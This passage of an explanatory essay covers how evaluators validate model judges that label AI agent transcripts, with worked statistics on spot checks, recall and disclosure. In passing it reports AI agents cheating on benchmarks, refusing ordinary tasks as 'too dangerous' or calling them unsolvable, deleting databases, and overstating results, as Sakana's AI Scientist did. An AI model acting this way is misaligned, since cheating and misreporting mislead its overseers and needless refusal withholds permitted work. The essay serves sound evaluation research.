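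An invented example shows how the score can rise. Suppose a judge labels 100 transcripts and gets 80 right. A person working alone would get 85 right, with errors independent of the judge's. Now suppose the person sees the judge's label first and accepts it in 60% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed.

| | Person labels alone | Person sees the judge's label first |
| --- | --- | --- |
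| Person's labels that are correct | 85 | 82 |
| Labels on which the judge and the person agree | 71 | 88 |
| Judge's 20 errors that the person corrects | 17 | 7 |

An evaluator who used the person's labels as the answer key would put the judge's accuracy at 88% instead of 71%, although the true figure is 80% in both cases. The person would also correct only seven of the judge's errors instead of 17.

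Accepting suggestions can improve the final labels if the model is more accurate than the person. If the judge were right on 95 transcripts, the same habit would raise the person's accuracy from 85% to 91%, but the person would still let through about three of the judge's five errors. That might be acceptable to an evaluator who only wants good labels. Measuring how often the judge is wrong requires people to label the transcripts before they see its answers. Mohl and colleagues' study did not meet this requirement, because its graders could see the scanners' output.

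An opinion article in the Hindustan Times argues that readers cannot tell from the phrase "human-reviewed" what a person checked. It cites an analysis of 284 papers that evaluated long generated texts. More than half of the papers did not report whether their human reviewers agreed with one another.

Written explanations are even easier to approve than labels, because the draft also determines which evidence the reviewer sees. Suppose a model writes that agent B failed mainly because it planned badly, and cites three transcripts. The reviewer opens all three, finds bad planning in each and approves the explanation. If the reviewer had first read 20 of B's failures chosen at random and written down a cause for each, they might have found that the main cause was a missing software package, which stopped 14 of the 20 runs.

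## How much human checking does a claim need?

The amount of checking depends on the claim. One confirmed refusal is enough to show that a model sometimes refuses. Estimating how often it refuses requires human labels on a random sample, often of a few hundred transcripts. A claim that it never refuses requires evidence that the judge would have detected a refusal if one had occurred.

### Seven steps, and who does them

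Dubois and colleagues set out a seven-step procedure in their guide to transcript analysis and illustrate it with their refusal judge. A model had done worse than expected on a set of cybersecurity puzzles, and the researchers wanted to know whether they could trust the scores. They had 1,247 transcripts from four models.

| Step | What the researchers did | What software or a model can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
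| 1. Define the purpose | Asked whether the evaluation had worked as intended | Very little |
| 2. Prepare the logs | Removed empty and incomplete runs | Most of it, once people decide what to exclude |
| 3. Explore | Read low-scoring transcripts and found agents calling key steps "too dangerous" | Search for phrases, count errors, suggest patterns |
| 4. Refine the question | Narrowed it to refusals and listed the signs of one | Suggest signs to look for |
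| 5. Build the judge | Defined four categories and tried them on 10 transcripts, then 20 | Label the transcripts, improve the prompt |
| 6. Validate the judge | Labelled a set of transcripts by hand | Compare the two sets of labels |
| 7. Use the results | Counted refusals for each model | Calculate rates, rerun the refused tasks |

Evaluators are often tempted to skip the reading in step 3. Dubois and colleagues suggest starting with transcripts that look odd, such as a success after very few steps or a failure on an easy task by a model that had solved harder ones. Small trials matter too: in step 5, the judge sometimes kept working on the cybersecurity puzzle instead of grading the transcript, so the researchers had to mark more clearly where the transcript began and ended.

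In the step 6 validation, the judge closely matched human labels on 400 transcripts, with an F1 score of 0.998 for whether the agent refused and 99.0% accuracy across the four categories. But a single researcher supplied the human labels, and it is unclear which model produced these results. Dubois and colleagues name GPT-5 as the judge they validated, then attribute the result to Sonnet 4. This matters because, as they advise elsewhere in the guide, evaluators should validate a judge again whenever they change the model.

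The researchers also changed a definition after seeing the results. Some agents had given up by claiming the task was unsolvable, so the researchers counted this as an indirect refusal and tested the new definition on the same transcripts. The change was sensible, but a final test should use transcripts that weren't used to revise the definition.

### The burden of proof

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for this kind of work. Evaluators should decide what kind of conclusion they want to test, make sure the logs contain what they need to test it, check the judge's labels against human ones, and measure how the labels relate to success and failure.

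The choice of conclusion sets the burden of proof. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a search for coding agents that delete databases. Such incidents are rare, so a person can easily check every flag, and the judge should therefore flag anything suspicious. An evaluator who wants to know whether a behaviour makes success more likely has to control both kinds of error. For refusals, the differences look like this:

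| Claim | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| "The model sometimes refuses." | One refusal that a person has confirmed |
| "It refuses 12% of tasks." | The judge's error rates, from human labels on a random sample |
| "It never refuses." | Many transcripts, and a judge with high recall |
| "It refuses more often than model A." | Human labels for both models, in case the judge treats them differently |
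| "Refusals lower its score." | An experiment, such as rerunning the refused tasks with a prompt the model accepts |

CAISI used human review to validate each instance of successful cheating it reported, so false flags should not explain the figures of 0.1% to 4.8% that Hamin and Edelman give. However, the judges may have missed other cases. The figures therefore support the claim that agents cheat on these benchmarks, but not a claim about how rarely they do it.

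Even a single incident can be hard to confirm if the records are incomplete. To decide whether an agent broke a rule, a person needs the exact instructions it received. When CAISI reviewed its own prompts, it found that it had never told agents working on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, not to look up answers online. On another benchmark, it had banned looking up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, although it considered downloading the source code legitimate. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that clearer rules also reduced its judges' false flags.

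The last principle is to relate labels to outcomes, starting with a count of how many runs with the behaviour succeeded. If agents cheat only in runs they fail anyway, cheating has not inflated the score. The next step is to calculate a risk ratio, which is the success rate in runs with the behaviour divided by the rate in runs without it.

Errors in the labels distort this ratio. Suppose that agents lose track of their plan in 200 of 1,000 runs. They succeed in 60 of those runs (30%) and in 480 of the other 800 (60%), so the true ratio is 0.5. A judge with 70% recall and 90% specificity would flag 140 of the 200 runs and 80 of the others. If its errors are unrelated to success, the success rate would be 41% in the flagged runs and 58% in the rest. The ratio would then be 0.71, an apparent drop of 29% instead of 50%. If the judge is given the outcomes and flags lost plans more readily in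 failed runs, it could exaggerate the drop instead.

### What a clean spot check proves

Dubois and colleagues found it hard to decide how many transcripts to label. They settled on 25% of the dataset, following earlier work, and list the question as open. But a fixed percentage is a poor guide, because the strength of a random check depends mainly on the number of items checked.

Suppose that a share *e* of a judge's labels are wrong and a person checks *n* of them at random. The chance of finding no errors is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean check, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

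**(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *e* ≈ 3/*n***

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *e* is close to −*e* when *e* is small.

| Labels checked, all correct | Error rate could still be as high as |
| --- | --- |
| 25 | 11% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A two-sided 95% interval gives a slightly higher limit of about 3.7/*n*. A quarter of 100 transcripts is only 25, and finding no errors in 25 still leaves room for an error rate of roughly 10%. A quarter of 12,000 is 3,000, far more than most claims need. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 31 correct flags out of 31 are compatible with a false-flag rate as high as about 9%. If a person finds one error in 60 labels instead of none, the limit rises from 5% to about 8%.

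These limits hold only for a random sample. Sixty transcripts from the top of a list might all come from the same easy task.

The formula also applies to claims that a behaviour is absent or very rare. If a judge that catches a share *r* of real cases searches *N* transcripts and finds none, the behaviour could still occur in up to about 3/(*N* × *r*) of runs. For 1,000 transcripts, that limit is 0.4% with a recall of 70%, but 3% with a recall of 10%. A person who carefully read 100 transcripts and found nothing could also rule out rates above 3%, so the judge with 10% recall provides no stronger evidence from 1,000.

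Recall is especially hard to measure for a behaviour that nobody has seen, because there are no real cases to test the judge on. Dubois and colleagues suggest using synthetic examples when real cases are rare. These may be easier to spot than real ones, as inserted errors were in some tests of failure diagnosis, so the measured recall could be higher than the judge's true recall.

### The transcripts nobody flagged

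Checking only the flagged transcripts leaves recall unknown, and checking a few of the others can give a badly misleading estimate of it. Suppose a judge searches 10,000 transcripts for cheating and flags 400. Cheating occurred in 300 of those and in 200 of the 9,600 it did not flag, so its recall is 60%.

Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling from each of the judge's categories, and Kirgis and colleagues recommend a balanced subset. An evaluator following this advice might label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged transcripts, and would typically find about 75 cases of cheating in the first group and two in the second. To estimate recall, the evaluator has to weight these counts, because each flagged transcript in the sample represents four in the full set and each unflagged one represents 96. The weighted estimate is 300 / (300 + 192), or 61%, whereas the unweighted counts would give 75/77,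 or 97%.

Even the corrected figure is very uncertain, because it rests on two transcripts. The 95% interval for two in 100 runs from about 0.2% to 7%, so the judge could have missed about 20 to 680 cases, and its recall could be about 31% to 93%. People have to read more of the unflagged transcripts to narrow this range. If they read 300 and found no cheating, the judge would probably have missed fewer than 100 cases, and its recall would be at least 76%.

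Reading logs at random is an inefficient way to find rare behaviour. Hamin and Edelman report successful cheating in at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs. At exactly that rate, someone who read 300 random logs would have a 41% chance of seeing none.

CAISI found it useful to start with "overzealous" judges that flag too much, such as every internet search or every successful solution that differs from the expected one. People then review the flags and tighten the rubric. This makes it less likely that a whole type of cheating goes unnoticed. CAISI also looks at transcripts on which judges disagree, and stores the human labels so it can test later versions against them. A broad judge can still miss things, so people also need to check a random sample of what it doesn't flag.

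### Forty claims in one report

A report contains many claims, and small error rates add up. If a report makes 40 independent claims and each has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 40 are right is:

**0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45**

Reports of this kind would average fewer than one wrong claim each, but more than half would contain at least one. For a 95% chance that the whole report is right, each claim would need to be about 99.87% reliable. Confirming that reliability would require checking more than 2,300 claims without finding an error, which is too many for an ordinary spot check.

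Errors in real reports cluster. A model that opens the wrong results file, for example, may get ten numbers wrong at once. At the same average error rate, more reports are therefore entirely correct than if errors were independent, but the reports with errors contain more of them.

Checking a random sample of claims from a single report is not very reassuring either. If a person checks ten of the 40 claims and finds them all correct, they can be 95% confident only that no more than nine of the other 30 are wrong. It makes more sense to check every claim that a decision depends on. If there are five such claims, the chance that all of them are right is about 90% even without checking, and a person can probably verify five claims properly in the time available.

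### Making each check cheaper

In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that the main effort in checking a model-written research report is tracing its claims to the evidence, not reading it. They propose four measures of how easy a report is to audit: how much of it has a recorded source, whether the sources support the claims, whether conflicts in the evidence are visible, and how much effort an audit takes.

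A link to the right message can save a lot of reading. Dubois and colleagues suggest examining about five turns on either side of a moment of interest. If a turn is one message, a person checking a flag would read 11 messages instead of the several hundred in a long transcript. In Inspect Scout, the open-source tool they use, the judge's explanation includes links to the relevant messages, according to Meridian Labs' *Workflow*. Judges sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript, and asking them to cite passages reduces these false claims.

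A record of what an agent did is not enough to check a claim, because it doesn't show which evidence supports which sentence. Rasheed and colleagues describe a case in which Sakana's AI Scientist set out to reduce the computing cost of training a model without losing accuracy. Its method raised both accuracy and cost, but its paper still claimed "improved training efficiency" and cited the accuracy result. A link from that claim to the accuracy score would have led to a real number from the right experiment. The record would have revealed the problem only if it also linked the claim to the original goal and the cost figures.

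Links can also be wrong. Rasheed and colleagues cite an audit of research agents in which citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. They argue for better links but don't measure how much time links save. Links also can't speed up checking a claim that something never happened, because the evidence is the whole set of transcripts.

### What to disclose

A reader can judge a model-written interpretation only if the report describes how people checked it. The description should identify the judge and its version, give the prompts, explain how many items people checked and how they chose them, list the errors they found, and name the person who approved the conclusions. For a refusal study, it could be as short as this invented example:

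> GPT-5 labelled 1,247 transcripts with version 3 of the prompt in the appendix and flagged 147 as refusals. A researcher who had not seen the labels read 60 random flagged transcripts and 300 random unflagged ones. She found four false flags and two missed refusals. The team lead compared the five main conclusions with the transcripts and approved them.

A reader can calculate from this that the judge's precision was about 93% and its recall about 95%, which they could not do from the label "human-reviewed" alone.

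Software can record much of this information automatically. Inspect Scout saves the judge's version and the exact code version with each set of results. It also lets people add labels while looking at the judge's answer, which Meridian Labs says is sometimes more convenient. This risks automation bias, and Dubois and colleagues advise that human labellers should ideally not see the judge's output. A report should state whether they did.

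Inspect Scout's summary shows balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, which can be high even when most flags are wrong. A judge with 90% recall and 90% specificity has a balanced accuracy of 90%, but if only 2% of transcripts contain the behaviour, about 84% of its flags are false. Reports should give precision and recall separately.

### What official bodies ask for

Official guidance covers the labels and the statistics in more detail than the written conclusions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators check judges against human labels, and asks them to keep the judge's logs as well as the agent's. It describes automated evaluations as particularly valuable alongside "periodic human review". But its guidance explicitly leaves the interpretation of results out of scope.

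The Network also treats preregistration as best practice, and its definition includes approving draft reports of the results before testing begins. If those drafts state the claims the team expects to make, a reviewer could see which claims appeared only after the results came in and check those more carefully.

CAISI focuses on finding cheating. It encourages evaluators to disclose their review methods and share transcripts, or at least a representative subset. After people discovered that agents could find bug fixes in a project's version history, published SWE-bench logs let outsiders assess how much this had affected the leaderboard. CAISI also contributed several of its practices to the seven-step guide, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

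NIST published a draft of broader voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for each test item, and qualify their claims. The draft treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want NIST to call it a prerequisite for meaningful safety evaluation, because their own judge found incorrect charges and refunds that final scores would not have revealed. They also say reports should not present a single run as proof of reliable ability.

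A companion publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A model-written report that says "A is more accurate than B" should specify which kind of accuracy this refers to, and a human reviewer can often check this without opening a transcript.

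NIST also recommends that evaluators state their statistical model and its assumptions. To show why evaluators should look beyond averages, it describes two sets of tasks on which models scored about 83%. On one, the models were fairly consistent on each question but varied more between questions. On the other, they were less consistent when they answered the same question again. Reporting only the average would hide this difference.

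The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is the closest of these documents to a legal requirement. According to the Network, its safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. As the Network summarizes it, this requirement concerns the quality of the evaluation, not who must check it. A developer that relies on a model judge would still find it hard to demonstrate internal validity without comparing some of the judge's labels with human ones.

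### The case against checking everything

The most obvious objection to universal human review is that it takes too much time and money. CAISI considered it infeasible to read every transcript in its search for cheating, and the research organisation RAND describes expert grading as expensive and slow. At 10,000 words each, the 6,390 transcripts in the UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* would take one person more than two years to read. A random sample of 300 would take five weeks of full-time work, and a sample of 60 one week. Even sampling takes a lot of time if every judge and label needs its own check.

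Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that an evaluator with a fixed budget should run more tests instead of paying for strong models to read long transcripts repeatedly. They reply that evaluators usually learn more from reading a few logs closely than from additional runs. That is plausible when something may be wrong with the test, but less so when the main problem is noise. If one agent solves 62 of 100 tasks and another solves 58, reading their transcripts cannot show which would do better on new tasks of the same kind.

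Speed matters when an evaluator has to act on a label immediately. Dubois and colleagues note that a judge can flag refusals so that evaluators can try again to get the model to do the task. A false flag leads to one unnecessary run, which takes much less effort than having a person read the transcript first.

Finally, human reviewers make mistakes, so spot checks can miss errors. If a reviewer notices only half of the wrong labels, 60 checks that find no errors are consistent with an error rate of up to about 10%, rather than 5%. Reviews of the TAU-bench airline tasks suggest that human error is a problem in practice. Manual reviews by Amazon and by Kirgis and colleagues agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also agreed with Amazon's review on 41 tasks, while GPT-5 agreed with it on only 35.

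Someone has to settle each disputed task by comparing the policy, the database and the answer key, then record the reason for the decision so that others can check it.
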